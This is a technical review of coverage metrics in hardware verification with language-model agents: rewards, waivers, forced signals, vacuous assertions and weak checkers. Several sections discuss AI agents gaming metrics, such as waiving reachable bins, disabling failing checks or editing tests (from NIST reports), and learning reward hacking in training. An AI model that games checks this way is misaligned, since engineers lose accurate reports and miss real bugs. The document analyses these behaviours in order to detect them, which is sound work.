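The weights matter less than they appear to. Like CHORUS, CovR turns rewards into advantages within a group of testbenches. If every testbench in the group runs, the constant 0.15 and the factor 0.85 cancel out, so CHORUS's reward of 1 + coverage would give the same advantages for the same coverage figures.

The two rewards differ only when some testbenches fail. If a testbench that would have covered 90% does not compile, CHORUS lowers its reward by 1.90, as much as for 38 separate 5-point drops in coverage. CovR lowers it by 0.895, as much as for about 21 such drops. CovR therefore leaves the model somewhat freer to attempt complicated stimulus that might not compile.

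### CovR inside two verification systems

Abdelatty and colleagues then put CovR into two existing systems, CorrectBench and PRO-V-R1, replacing each system's own stimulus with CovR's. In both systems, a language model reads the specification and writes a reference model, and the system compares the design's outputs with the reference model's. The researchers used 203 designs from the VerilogEval and RTLLM benchmarks and the 83 designs from the benchmark by Pinckney and colleagues.

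For each design, they made 10 mutants and recorded whether the complete test environment detected all of them and whether it passed on the correct RTL. The table shows the results with the original stimulus and with CovR's.

| System and designs | Coverage | Environments that detected all 10 mutants | Environments that passed on correct RTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectBench, 203 designs | 20.8% → 43.1% | 6.9% → 9.4% | 36.0% → 22.2% |
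| CorrectBench, 83 designs | 1.4% → 25.6% | 1.2% → 0.0% | 8.4% → 14.5% |
| PRO-V-R1, 203 designs | 67.2% → 79.3% | 28.6% → 32.0% | 52.2% → 48.3% |
| PRO-V-R1, 83 designs | 38.2% → 55.4% | 1.2% → 1.2% | 42.2% → 36.1% |
| Average change, in points | +18.95 | +1.19 | −4.46 |

Coverage rose in all four comparisons, by 12 to 24 points. The share of environments that detected every mutant rose in two, stayed the same in one and fell in one. On the 83 harder designs, 1.2% is a single environment, so those two comparisons provide almost no evidence about mutant detection. Across all four comparisons, the number of environments that detected every mutant rose from 74 to 85 out of 572.

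The all-mutants measure gives no credit for partial success, so an environment that detects nine of ten mutants counts the same as one that detects none. Its rise of about 1 point, compared with 19 points for coverage, therefore doesn't show how much bug finding improved. If an environment had an independent 30% chance of detecting each mutant, doubling that to 60% would raise its chance of detecting all ten only from nearly zero to 0.6%. Smaller improvements have a much larger effect near the top of the scale, where a rise from 90% to 95% per mutant would raise the chance of detecting all ten from 35% to 60%. The average number of mutants detected would have been easier to interpret, but Abdelatty and colleagues do not report it.

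Poor reference models also lower the measure. With CovR's stimulus, 64.5% of CorrectBench's environments for the 203 designs ran, but only 22.2% passed on correct RTL. The other 42% ran but reported errors on correct designs. They would probably have reported errors on most mutants too, so if those detections counted, far more than 9.4% of environments should have had a perfect result. Mutant detections therefore seem to count only when the environment passes on the correct design. If so, no stimulus could have raised CorrectBench's figure above 22.2% with those reference models.

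On that assumption, the results look better for CovR. Among CorrectBench environments that passed on the correct RTL, the share that detected all mutants rose from 14 of 73 (19%) to 19 of 45 (42%). For PRO-V-R1 on the same 203 designs, it rose from 58 of 106 (55%) to 65 of 98 (66%). These comparisons are not quite fair, because environments that still pass under more demanding stimulus probably have better reference models or easier designs. Still, they suggest that bad checks hid some of the benefit.

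### More failures on correct designs

The share of environments that passed on correct RTL fell by an average of 4.46 points. Abdelatty and colleagues consider this a success, arguing that the new stimulus exposed faults in the generated reference models that the old stimulus had missed.

Optimizing coverage could plausibly find more bugs. A reference model that is wrong about simultaneous reads and writes on a full FIFO will match a correct FIFO's output until a test produces that case. Better stimulus would turn the pass into a failure, and an engineer could then correct the model. Abdelatty and colleagues give an example with a 16-bit register whose two halves have separate enable signals. CovR's stimulus revealed an error in PRO-V-R1's reference model that the original stimulus had not.

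One example can't explain every new failure, though. Because the RTL is correct, the fault must be in the test environment, but not necessarily in the reference model. CovR's stimulus could include inputs for which the specification defines no behavior, or it could be poorly suited to checks written for a different driver. For PRO-V-R1, the researchers also had to record signals from a CovR simulation and convert them to another format, and a timing error during that process could cause a mismatch.

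The average also combines changes in opposite directions. On the 83 harder designs, CorrectBench's pass rate rose by 6 points, mainly because many more of its environments ran (48.2%, up from 9.6%). Among the environments that ran, the share that passed on correct RTL fell from 7 of 8 to 12 of 40 on these designs, and from 73 of 88 to 45 of 131 on the other 203. This share fell much less for PRO-V-R1, whose environments nearly all ran before and after. The 4.46-point average change therefore doesn't measure how many faults in reference models were newly exposed. The true number could be considerably higher, or lower if many of the failures have other causes.

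To find out, the researchers could run the old and new stimulus against the same reference models and examine a sample of the designs where only the new stimulus fails. Until someone does this, PRO-V-R1's results are the better evidence for their reading, because the number of working environments hardly changed. Even there, the fall on the 203 designs amounts to only eight environments.

### When coverage guidance helps

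Coverage guidance clearly helped with logic that random tests seldom reach. The docking controller is the best example, and ChipFuzzer's translation cache result shows that language models can find similarly hard-to-reach states by reasoning. Coverage guidance also helped when it was used to choose among tests that were already varied, and when it was combined with guidance from past bugs. In the last two cases, something other than the coverage score kept the tests diverse or aimed them at likely faults.

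Optimizing coverage directly helped little or not at all on designs that random tests could already cover, when the generator stopped as soon as it reached its target. It also did not help DifuzzRTL and ProcessorFuzz, although this may be due as much to their metrics and limited range of programs as to the use of coverage itself.

Most of these experiments changed several things along with coverage. Gay and colleagues kept the number of steps equal but compared two entirely different generators. Wang and colleagues isolated the coverage stage, but that stage ran far fewer tests than the older fuzzers needed for the same coverage. CovR used a newly trained model and a loop that repeatedly revises its stimulus, so any capable generator given the same number of attempts might have detected some of the extra mutants. Only Bölcskei and colleagues changed the feedback alone, and they used fuzzers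 that mutate programs rather than a trained language model.

Abdelatty and colleagues already have most of what a better experiment would need. One of their models averaged 78.3% coverage on the 203 designs with a single attempt before reinforcement learning and 88.5% afterwards, but they used only the later version in CorrectBench and PRO-V-R1. They could run both versions there with the same reference models and the same number of simulated cycles, and count every mutant detected. This would show how many more faults the model finds when its coverage rises by 10 points.

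## Can coverage rise because the count changed?

Coverage is the number of bins hit divided by the number of bins counted. Better tests raise coverage by hitting more bins, but a team can also raise it by removing or merging bins, or by making the simulator record hits that the design's real inputs could never produce. Engineers often have good reasons to do these things, so a harmful change can look much like a routine one.

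### Waiving bins

Suppose a test suite has hit 90 of 100 bins. Waivers change the figure as follows:

- no waivers: 90 ÷ 100 = 90%
- five waivers: 90 ÷ 95 = 94.7%
- ten waivers: 90 ÷ 90 = 100%

Hitting the last ten bins would also have given 100%, so someone who sees only the percentage can't tell whether the team hit them or stopped counting them. If those ten were the hard bins from the earlier example, they held 92% of the expected bugs.

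A waiver is correct when no legal input can reach the bin. Cadence, which sells verification tools, gives the example of a module that supports 8-, 16- and 32-bit accesses in a chip that uses only 32-bit accesses. Excluding the two unused blocks of code raises the module's block coverage from 83% to 89%, which would fit a change from 25 of 30 blocks to 25 of 28. The new figure describes this chip better, although the tests are the same.

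Cadence adds that teams generally store such exclusions and reuse them on later generations of the chip to avoid repeating the analysis. But if the next chip uses 8-bit accesses, the old exclusion will keep relevant code out of the coverage count.

### Merging bins and dropping crosses

The twelve-cycle FIFO test from earlier can have at least four different coverage scores, depending on what the engineer counts.

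| What the engineer counts | Bins | Bins hit | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each occupancy from 0 to 4, crossed with operation | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Empty, partly full or full, crossed with operation | 12 | 8 | 67% |
| Empty or not empty, crossed with operation | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| Occupancy and operation separately, with no cross | 9 | 9 | 100% |

Merging occupancies 1, 2 and 3 into "partly full" does little harm, because the FIFO should treat them alike. It is a mistake to include "full" in the same bin, though. The faulty FIFO's bug is triggered by a simultaneous read and write at four words, and after that merge, a simultaneous read and write at three words fills the same bin. Two more cycles at the end of the test, while the buffer is empty, fill the two bins missing from that cross. The longer test then scores 100% on this cross without triggering the bug.

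Engineers have to leave some crosses out. *Coverage closure isn’t done when the number hits 100%* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, recommends crossing only the fields whose combinations trigger distinct behavior according to the specification. In the post's example, a long write near the top of the address range wraps around to the bottom, but no coverpoint or cross includes that combination of length and address. A reviewer would have to know about the wraparound to see that the omission was a mistake.

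Lowering a threshold can help a suite reach closure without changing the list of bins. If the target drops from 95% to 90%, a suite at 90% passes. If the number of hits required to cover a bin drops from ten to one, the coverage percentage itself rises, because bins with one to nine hits now count.

### When the model writes the list

An AI agent that writes its own coverage model also decides how many bins it has to fill. *UCAgent* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model reads a design's documents, lists the features, turns them into bins and writes tests to fill them. OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) consistently reached 100% functional coverage, with an average of 73 bins per design. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) averaged 137. The two models' percentages are not comparable because each is measured against a different list. If GPT-5's bins were a subset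 of Claude's, filling all of them would fill only 53% of Claude's, though Claude may instead have split the same situations more finely.

A shorter list also makes the remaining work easier. Wang, Yao and colleagues say a third model, Qwen3-Coder-Plus, was fast partly because it wrote fewer bins, which led to fewer failures when it generated tests. However, its functional coverage averaged 90.1%, the lowest of the three models.

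UCAgent's automatic checks compare the feature list with the coverage model in both directions, so they catch a feature that disappears between the two but not one that the AI never listed. Catching that omission requires a list from someone else. *DVBench* (Qian, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 95 verification tasks, uses required features written by human experts for each design, so an agent that omits a feature is still scored against it. On a measure that combines accuracy and completeness, feature lists by GPT-6 Astra scored 92% to 94%, and those by Claude Opus 5.5 scored 78.5%. Recent models therefore identify most of what they should test, but a coverage figure based on their own lists would not show what they missed.

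Mutation scores have the same weakness, because a mutant that fails to compile can drop out of the total. *CLOSER-Bench* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for hardware agents, prevents this.

### Forcing signals and breaking input rules

Forcing raises the number of hits without changing the list of bins. For example, a test could force the FIFO's occupancy counter to the impossible values 5, 6 and 7. Coverage would rise from 62.5% to 100%, just as it would if those bins were waived. Forcing is worse than waiving here, because the report then shows that the tests exercised three states that do not exist in practice.

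Forcing can also fill a bin that real inputs could have reached. If a test forces the counter to 4 and then requests a read and a write together, the simulator marks the FIFO's dangerous cell as hit, but the storage doesn't hold the data that a full buffer would. A scoreboard would probably report errors unrelated to the bug, and an engineer might well dismiss them.

Engineers sometimes have a legitimate reason to force a signal's value. Security chips, for example, contain detectors for values that should never occur unless an attacker or a physical fault disturbs the circuit, and forcing those values may be the only way to trigger the detectors.

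A test that breaks the rules for using the ordinary inputs can produce equally misleading hits. Mohan (2026) calls these "dirty coverage" in *Specification-Grounded Adaptive Triage and Formal Invariant Exclusion Synthesis*, which presents ARGUS, a system that generates tests with a language model and writes exclusion lists. When Mohan removed the step that extracts input rules from the specification, 8 of 31 tests for one Google design broke a rule and failed the scoreboard. Without a scoreboard, their hits would have looked valid.

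People write invalid tests too. Vedantam used a hand-written FIFO testbench for more than 50 days before a separate monitor revealed that it timed some read requests by the write clock instead of the read clock. As a result, the FIFO sometimes performed extra reads and the data no longer matched. Vedantam warns that generated tests can also close coverage with invalid inputs, but has not measured how often they do.

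### What CovAgent failed to reach

Knowing why bins are still empty when an agent stops helps us judge whether its waivers are likely to be right. Patel, Chhabria and Arora (2026) investigated this in *Understanding Inference-Time Token Allocation and Coverage Limits in Agentic Hardware Verification* by running CovAgent on 19 designs of 101 to 8,580 lines.

CovAgent comes in two versions. The general one is OpenAI's Codex CLI, a coding agent that can run any command in an isolated workspace. The specialized one has seven tools, including one that writes a test, compiles it, simulates it and reads the coverage in a single step, and it receives a prioritized list of coverage gaps after each round. Both versions used GPT-5.2 in the main comparison. The rules forbid them to force internal signals or to test a submodule on its own, so every hit should come from driving the design's real inputs.

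A run ends at 100% coverage, after five rounds without progress, or when the model runs out of room for more text. Both versions reached 100% on 12 of the 13 simpler designs. On the six complex ones, the specialized version leveled off at 96% to 99%. It usually matched or beat the general version's coverage while using 4 to 13 times fewer tokens (the units of text that language models read and write), but it did worse on a memory-card controller.

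At the end of each run, the agent labels every coverage gap as unreachable, dead code, a possible bug or something that needs more effort, and drafts an exclusion list for engineers to review. Patel and colleagues took six designs that fell short of 100% coverage and sorted their gaps by cause into six categories. A verification expert examined each gap to confirm why the agent had missed it.

| Cause of the gap | Share of unfilled bins | Could real inputs fill it? |
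|---|---|---|
| Signals wired to a constant | 4.1% | No |
| Situations that need an astronomical number of cycles | 0.01% | Not in practice |
| Dead or purely defensive code | 2.7% | No |
| Multi-step protocol sequences | 40.2% | Yes |
| Pipelines that several modules must fill together | 49.9% | Yes |
| Narrow timing or rare inputs | 2.3% | Yes |

About 7% of the gaps were structural limits, and about 92% were reachable behavior that the agent had failed to produce. Filling the gaps in the Ethernet controller, for example, required simulating the devices it connects to, which would send it properly formed frames and answer its requests. In such cases, the agent correctly diagnosed what was missing but failed to build it.

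The paper also gives a very different count, 38 structural gaps and 35 reachable ones, without explaining how it relates to the percentages. These may be groups of bins with a shared cause, since one missing protocol sequence can leave thousands of bins empty. If so, an engineer reviewing the groups would find that about half deserved a waiver, but wrongly waiving the other half would hide 92% of the unfilled bins.

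### How accurate would a waiver need to be?

If an agent simply waived every bin it could not fill, more than nine in ten of its waivers on designs like these would be wrong. An agent that tries to tell the two kinds of bin apart would do better, but the proportions still work against it. Suppose 1,000 bins remain, of which 70 are unreachable and 930 reachable, and the agent judges 95% of each kind correctly:

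- unreachable bins it waives: 70 × 0.95 = 66.5
- reachable bins it waives: 930 × 0.05 = 46.5
- share of waivers that are wrong: 46.5 ÷ 113 = 41%

To keep its error rate below 5%, the agent could waive at most three of the 930 reachable bins, even if it recognized all 70 unreachable ones. Patel and colleagues do not report how often the expert disagreed with the agent's labels, so we don't know how close CovAgent comes to this accuracy. They send the exclusion lists to engineers, which is sensible either way.

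The result of the calculation depends on the mix of gaps. In a design with a lot of unused logic, a larger share of the gaps would be unreachable, so more of the agent's waivers would be correct. For the same reason, an agent's waivers may get worse when its tests do, because an agent that gives up early leaves more reachable bins among the ones it has to judge.

### Waivers in UVMarvel

*UVmarvel* (Ye, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to propose waivers as well as generate tests. The system builds testbenches for subsystems made up of several blocks. For each uncovered point, conventional software traces the signals involved back to the subsystem's inputs and extracts the relevant code. GPT-4.1, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then use this code to propose new tests and flag points that appear unreachable. The system collects the flagged points as waiver candidates and can mark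 them as waived in the final report.

Ye and colleagues do not describe any review of these candidates by an engineer or a formal tool. They report average code coverage of 95.65% on six designs, but not how many points the models nominated or whether the count excluded any waived points.

The system runs every proposed test on the complete design, so a test that doesn't work leaves its bin empty and the models can try again. It doesn't check waivers this way, so a wrong waiver removes the point from the count and nothing prompts the models to return to it.

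Using three models offers limited protection. Their coverage differed by at most 0.3 percentage points on any design, which would be expected if the remaining points were truly unreachable, but also if all three models struggled with the same protocol sequences, as GPT-5.2 did in CovAgent. Agreement between the models would therefore be weak evidence for a waiver, and the paper does not say that the system requires them to agree.

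### Exclusions that come with a reason

ARGUS takes more care over exclusions. Mohan warns that language models used for this work may invent waivers, and ARGUS gives a structural reason for each exclusion, such as a signal wired to zero. On one Google design for AI chips, its tests raised coverage to 65.42%. ARGUS then excluded 2,756 of the 7,970 points, more than a third, and the reported figure became 100%.

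Many of these exclusions look sound. The design has a 16-bit address for a memory with 128 rows, which needs only seven bits, so the other nine never change. Those nine bits account for 1,094 of the 2,756 excluded points. Nearly all of the excluded points concern toggle coverage, which tends to include a lot of idle wiring.

Still, on all five designs in Mohan's main evaluation, ARGUS excluded every point its tests had not reached, 21,071 in total, whereas most of CovAgent's coverage gaps were reachable. The designs, tests and kinds of coverage differed, which could explain this difference. Mohan audited all the exclusions and found none that were wrong, but did not have an outside reviewer or a separate formal tool repeat the check.

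At least one group of exclusions is worth rechecking. In an OpenTitan UART, ARGUS excluded the top 12 bits of a 24-bit timeout counter as unreachable. The lowest of those bits would normally turn on after 4,096 counts, which is slow but not obviously impossible, and the paper doesn't explain what stops the counter before then. A team might reasonably waive such bits after weighing simulation time against risk, but the exclusion list presents them as mathematically unreachable.

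Other exclusions are right only for one version of a design. ARGUS excluded 4,016 points in an OpenTitan encryption block because Mohan had built it without masking, a defense that mixes secret data with random values. In a chip with masking turned on, the same points would belong to working security logic, and a team that reused these exclusions would not measure whether its tests exercised that logic.

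Formal tools can supply stronger evidence. In a Broadcom project that Cadence describes, engineers gave the merged coverage data to a tool that looks for unreachable code, and removed from the count only what it identified. This cut the review of coverage gaps from weeks to days. However, such tools can fail to reach an answer on large designs, where engineers most want help.

### Has an AI system been caught doing this?

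There seems to be no published case of an AI system deliberately gaming hardware coverage, for example by waiving bins it had identified as reachable or by forcing signals against instructions. Sigasi, which makes tools for hardware designers, has warned its customers about the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. But Sigasi's *The Hugging Face incident* says the incident "wasn't a chip design story" and argues by analogy.

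The lack of cases is only mildly reassuring, because few researchers have looked for them. CHORUS examined the stimulus behind its coverage gains in three designs and found no forced signals. Ye and colleagues neither counted nor checked their models' waivers.

The evidence from software is much better. In late 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, reported cheating it had found by searching the logs of its own agent evaluations. It confirmed the successful cases by hand. Some coding agents passed tests without fixing the underlying problem, for instance by disabling a failing check. Others edited the tests, which did not work because the scoring system restored the original files. Successful cheating was relatively rare on most of the benchmarks, but attempts were much more common.

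Waiving an unfilled bin to reach 100% is similar to disabling a failing check to pass. An agent with permission to edit the exclusion list could do this, probably more easily than it could disable a check, because waivers are a normal part of the job. Similar shortcuts are common in software. Saxena, Zhang and Raghunathan (2026) found that leading models could pass 16% of the tasks in five agent benchmarks without solving them.

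The models in NIST's logs are now old. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Nobody has measured whether they are also less likely to cheat on hardware coverage.

### Mistakes, training effects and deliberate gaming

A wrong waiver does not show that an agent cheated. The agent may have made an honest mistake, such as concluding that a signal never changes because it did not read the module that can change it. Engineers make such mistakes too. Samsung's team ruled out 36 combinations of cache states that later occurred in simulation.

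Training can also produce wrong waivers without any plan on the agent's part. CHORUS pays a reward of 1 + coverage, and its model writes only testbenches, so it has no way to waive anything. Suppose a similar program let the model submit an exclusion list and measured coverage afterwards. Four attempts at the same design all hit 90 of 100 bins, and two of them also waive the other ten:

- without waivers: 1 + 0.90 = 1.90
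- with ten waivers: 1 + 1.00 = 2.00

As in the earlier comparison of testbenches with and without scoreboards, the higher-scoring pair gets an advantage of +1 and the other pair −1. Training would make waivers more common whether or not the bins were reachable. This example is hypothetical, but DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek paper says AI agents are learning reward hacking during training* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has found agents learning to exploit loopholes in this way.

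A waiver is deliberate gaming only if the agent has reason to believe the bin is reachable and waives it anyway to reach the target. NIST, in its evaluations, counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood. That definition also suits a coverage report, because an untested reachable bin can hide a bug no matter why the agent waived it.

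The cause of a wrong waiver matters more to someone trying to prevent the next one. The exclusion list alone won't show the cause, but the agent's working notes might. CovAgent's agents often wrote down which protocol sequence a gap needed. If an agent did that and then listed the same bin as unreachable, an honest misreading of the code would be much less likely, although the agent might have lost track of its earlier diagnosis during a long run.

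## What does coverage hide when the checks are weak?

A team can count every coverage bin, fill them all through the design's real inputs, and still miss bugs that its tests triggered, because coverage does not depend on how well the testbench checks the results.

### Deleting every checker

Checkers read signals and report errors but drive nothing in the design, so an engineer can delete all of them without changing code coverage or functional coverage.

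Take a six-cycle test on the faulty FIFO, which drops a word when a read and a write arrive together on a full buffer. The test writes four words, reads and writes in the same cycle, and then idles. The "full" signal should stay on in the last cycle, but it turns off because the fifth word is missing. Three testbenches run this test with different checks:

| Checks in the testbench | Line and branch coverage of the faulty line | Cells filled in the 20-cell cross | Result |
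|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the output words and the "full" signal with a reference model | 100% | 6 | Fails |
| Compare only the output words | 100% | 6 | Passes |
| None | 100% | 6 | Passes |

Deleting a checker can even raise coverage, if the checker used to stop the simulation at the first error and the test now continues into new code. Assertion coverage does change, because the deleted assertions are no longer counted. Some teams also define their functional bins inside the scoreboard, so deleting that file would delete the bins too.

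Even a mature testbench can have large gaps in its checks. In *Verify the Verifier*, Sanchez Villalobos, Quinn and colleagues (2026) used a language model to plant 564 one-line bugs in four OpenTitan blocks, then ran OpenTitan's own functional tests. Every test passed for 241 of the bugs. After the researchers removed duplicates, harmless changes, bugs the tests never triggered and cases their tools could not handle, 68 bugs remained. These had changed the block's behavior during the tests without causing a failure, and the researchers confirmed that at least 41 violate OpenTitan's documentation.

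One of the four blocks is a pulse-width modulator, which produces a regular series of pulses. Its scoreboard never measures each pulse's delay, and it silently discards any pulse with an unexpected period, so a bug that changes the period passes. The researchers ran each test with a single random seed, so OpenTitan's usual larger runs might catch some of the 68.

Software has the same problem. In *Covered Is Not Checked*, Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain (2026) took branches covered by the tests of eleven Java projects, forced each one to go the other way, and reran the tests. For 18% of the covered branch outcomes, the change affected execution but no test failed. One method had full branch coverage, yet the tests missed the change for seven of its eight outcomes because they checked only that the resulting text existed and began with the right characters.

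Weak checks explain only part of that 18%. Of the 22 cases that the researchers examined closely, 11 needed a different input, eight did not affect the relevant result, and only two were visible errors that nobody had checked. However, more than half of the detections came from crashes, not assertions. RTL simulations rarely crash because of a bug. A FIFO that loses a word keeps running, so hardware teams probably depend more on their checkers.

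### Assertions that never apply

An engineer who wants to catch the FIFO's bug could write this assertion:

`(read && write && occupancy > 4) |=> full`

The arrow means that if the condition on the left holds in one cycle, the right side must hold in the next. The engineer meant `occupancy >= 4`. Since the buffer never holds more than four words, the condition as written is never true, and the assertion passes every simulation of both the correct and the faulty FIFO. Engineers call this a vacuous pass. A formal tool would even prove the assertion for all possible inputs. With `>=`, the assertion would fail on the faulty FIFO in the cycle after it loses the word.

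In simulation, assertion coverage (the share of assertions triggered) reveals assertions whose triggering condition can never be true, along with those whose condition the tests happened not to produce. For formal proofs, Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues also have the tool search for a sequence of inputs that makes each assertion's condition true, and they accept the proof only if the tool finds one.

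When a report shows that an assertion never triggered, engineers still have to read it carefully. An engineer might investigate the FIFO's assertion, find that no input can trigger it, and waive it as unreachable. The waiver would be correct for the condition as written, but the typing mistake would remain.

### Assertions that are true but trivial

A check for vacuous passes would not object to the earlier rule that "full" and "empty" are never both on, which applies in every cycle:

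`!(full && empty)`

Suppose the FIFO turns "full" on when its occupancy counter equals 4 and "empty" on when it equals 0. The assertion that the two signals are never on together would then hold even if the counter took random values, because no number equals both 4 and 0.

Three measures give very different pictures of this assertion:

- Its cone of influence (all the logic that could affect the two signals) includes the counter and the code that decides whether to accept a write, which is where the bug is.
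- Its proof coverage is the part of that logic that a formal tool needed for the proof. Here the tool needs only the two comparisons.
- Its mutant kills are the faulty copies of the design that violate it. It would catch a mutant that turned "full" on when the counter is not 4, but would miss nearly any fault in the counter.

A tool can easily calculate the cone by tracing connections backwards from the signals in the assertion. *AssertionForge* (2025), a paper on generating assertions, uses several kinds of coverage within the cone as its indicator of quality, on the grounds that they give a deeper view of each assertion's effectiveness. But the FIFO's trivial assertion has almost no effect even though its cone is large.

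A formal tool can derive proof coverage from the proof itself by identifying which parts of the design the proof relied on. *Efficient Generation of Inductive Validity Cores for Safety Properties* (2016) proposed using this information to help judge whether a set of properties is complete, and predicted that this would take considerably less computation than running mutants.

Even so, a proof can rely on a line without ruling out every fault in it. The proof of the corrected assertion, with `>=`, depends on the logic that updates the counter, so proof coverage would include it. A mutant that ignored writes whenever the buffer held two words would still survive, because the assertion applies only when the buffer is full.

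### How far the measures diverge

*AssertLLM2* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) applied all three measures to the same assertions. The researchers collected 83 open-source designs, including encryption cores, memory controllers and processors, and gave six language models a written specification of each one, but not the RTL. A formal tool then tried to prove the models' assertions on a trusted version of each design, and the researchers ran the proven assertions against 20 mutants per design.

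Each model wrote three sets of assertions for every design. The first three columns of figures are averages per set, and the last gives the result for all three sets combined.

| Model | Cone of influence | Proof coverage | Mutants killed | Mutants killed, sets combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.7% | 23.3% | 11.7% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.7% | 22.5% | 10.2% | 14.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.5% | 20.2% | 9.8% | 18.5% |
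| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.7% | 16.8% | 9.2% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Plus | 54.9% | 12.8% | 6.8% | 12.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 37.3% | 9.1% | 5.1% | 8.0% |

Claude's assertions were connected to about two thirds of the average design, but their proofs used less than a quarter of it, and the assertions caught fewer than one in eight mutants. A team that relied on the first figure would greatly overestimate how many bugs the assertions catch.

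For comparing models, the cheaper measures did better. Proof coverage puts the six models in exactly the same order as mutant kills do for a single set, and the cone of influence swaps only GPT-5.2 and Gemini. The agreement weakens when the sets are combined. Claude then has the highest figures for both the cone and proof coverage, but Gemini kills the most mutants. Combining Gemini's sets raised its cone of influence by only 4.4 points while nearly doubling its kills, which suggests that the extra assertions mostly checked the same logic in new ways. (The paper's text puts the highest combined kill rate in the high 20s, but its own table has 18.5%.)

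The measures also conflict on individual designs. On a circuit for the PRESENT cipher, Claude's assertions had almost complete cone and proof coverage but killed only a moderate share of mutants. On the xgate coprocessor, they killed a fair number despite low proof coverage.

These six models are now old, and newer ones write better checks. But in November 2026, Qian and colleagues found that the best agent in their benchmark, which used GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on only 21% of complete verification tasks. They judged each finished testbench on bug detection as well as compilation and coverage.

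### Feeding coverage back to the assertion writer

If language models leave much of a design unchecked, one remedy is to tell them which parts they missed. *CoverAssert* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) does this for two existing assertion generators. It splits the specification into short requirements and has a language model describe what each assertion is meant to check. It then uses these descriptions and the signals involved to match assertions to requirements, and sends the unmatched requirements back to the generator.

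On four designs, two rounds of feedback using GPT-4o raised branch coverage by an average of 9.57 points, statement coverage by 9.64 and toggle coverage by 15.69. These gains mean that the assertions were connected to more of the design. A requirement with no assertion is also a definite gap, so it is a sensible target.

The gains do not show that the new assertions catch more bugs, because the researchers never ran them on faulty designs. *Iterative LLM-Based Assertion Generation Using Syntax–Semantic Representations for Functional Coverage–Guided Verification* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a longer paper on the system, explains that the toggle figure counts signals within the assertions' cones of influence and divides that count by the number of signals in the largest cone for each design. A signal outside that cone does not count as a gap, so if no assertion for the FIFO touched the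 stored data, the data would not lower the score.

The gains also don't show how much the feedback contributed. The number of proven assertions rose from 226 to 421 across the four designs and two generators, and a larger set would probably reach more logic however the generator chose its targets. The researchers compared their system with simplified versions of itself, but not with a generator that just wrote more assertions. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, combining three sets of assertions raised every model's coverage without any feedback.

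The matching step could also accept a vacuous assertion. A language model might well describe the FIFO assertion with `occupancy > 4` as checking that a full buffer stays full during a simultaneous read and write. That description matches the requirement, so the system would stop prompting for a better assertion.

### A reference model with the same mistake

A reference model can contain the same mistake as the design even if nobody misreads the specification. Suppose someone writes the FIFO's reference model by reading the faulty RTL. The model then drops the same word as the design, so their outputs match and the six-cycle test passes, no matter how many outputs the scoreboard compares.

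Measuring the strength of the checks with mutation testing would not reveal the original fault. Each mutant is a copy of the faulty FIFO with one more fault added, so it behaves differently from the copied reference model, and good stimulus would expose the difference. The testbench could therefore have 100% coverage and an excellent mutation score with wrong expected values, and it would report an error only when an engineer fixed the FIFO.

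More demanding stimulus can expose errors in the reference model, as CovR's stimulus may have done, but only if the design does not have the same errors.

Language models can easily produce such copies, because many verification systems show them the RTL. Zheng and colleagues point out that if an assertion is derived from faulty RTL, a formal tool may prove it on that same RTL. Wu and colleagues tested the effect by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 the specification and a version of the design with five bugs. On some designs this helped, apparently because the model detected the conflict between the specification and the code and wrote assertions about it. On larger ones, including xgate and a processor called openMSP430, it found far fewer bugs than when given correct RTL. The researchers believe the faulty code misled it.

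Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues guard against this by taking required behavior only from the specification. In their system, one language model, with no access to the RTL, looks for contradictions between the specification and signals recorded during passing tests. A second model turns these contradictions into assertions. It receives a short excerpt of the RTL, but may use it only for signal names and for the conditions under which a requirement applies.

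With Claude Opus 5.5, this system confirmed 41 of the 68 bugs that OpenTitan's scoreboards had missed. Given only the specification and the signal declarations, the model wrote assertions that caught 11. The record of signals therefore helped a great deal, although the full system also had the RTL excerpt and ran separately for each bug.

The rule has a drawback, because specifications contain errors too. Of the 167 assertions that reached the formal tool, 86 failed on OpenTitan's original RTL. Many of them followed documentation that the RTL contradicts. For example, according to a pattern generator's documentation, disabling a channel resets it, but the RTL lets the channel finish its pattern. In the experiment, the researchers could reject these assertions automatically by running them on the original design. A team with a new design has no trusted version to compare with, so an engineer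 would have to investigate each failure.

### An error in the testbench

The stimulus needs checking as well as the design. Vedantam learned this while building an agent that closes functional coverage on three small designs. In each round, the agent gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 one unfilled bin, and the model writes a test to fill it.

| Design | Bins | Coverage before the agent started | Final coverage |
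|---|---|---|---|
| FIFO with two clocks | 36 | 91.7% | 100% |
| UART transmitter | 18 | 88.9% | 100% |
| Bridge between two buses | 46 | 67.4% | 100% |

All 12 of the runs that Vedantam counted reached 100% within the limit of eight rounds, and ten of them needed four or fewer.

The error was in the FIFO's hand-written testbench, which supplied the starting coverage and timed some read requests by the write clock. The write clock ticks every 10 nanoseconds and the read clock every 15. A request that lasted two write cycles, for example, would span either one or two ticks of the read clock, so the FIFO might perform one read or two.

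The mistake went unnoticed for more than 50 calendar days, until Vedantam added a monitor that checks the data under any stimulus. Vedantam did not count the tests run during that time. After the correction, a final round with 1,000 random seeds produced no data errors.

Vedantam checked one of the language model's tests by hand, but neither the monitor nor the scoreboard in the agent's stopping rule has checked the others. A generated test could therefore contain the same clock mistake and still close coverage.

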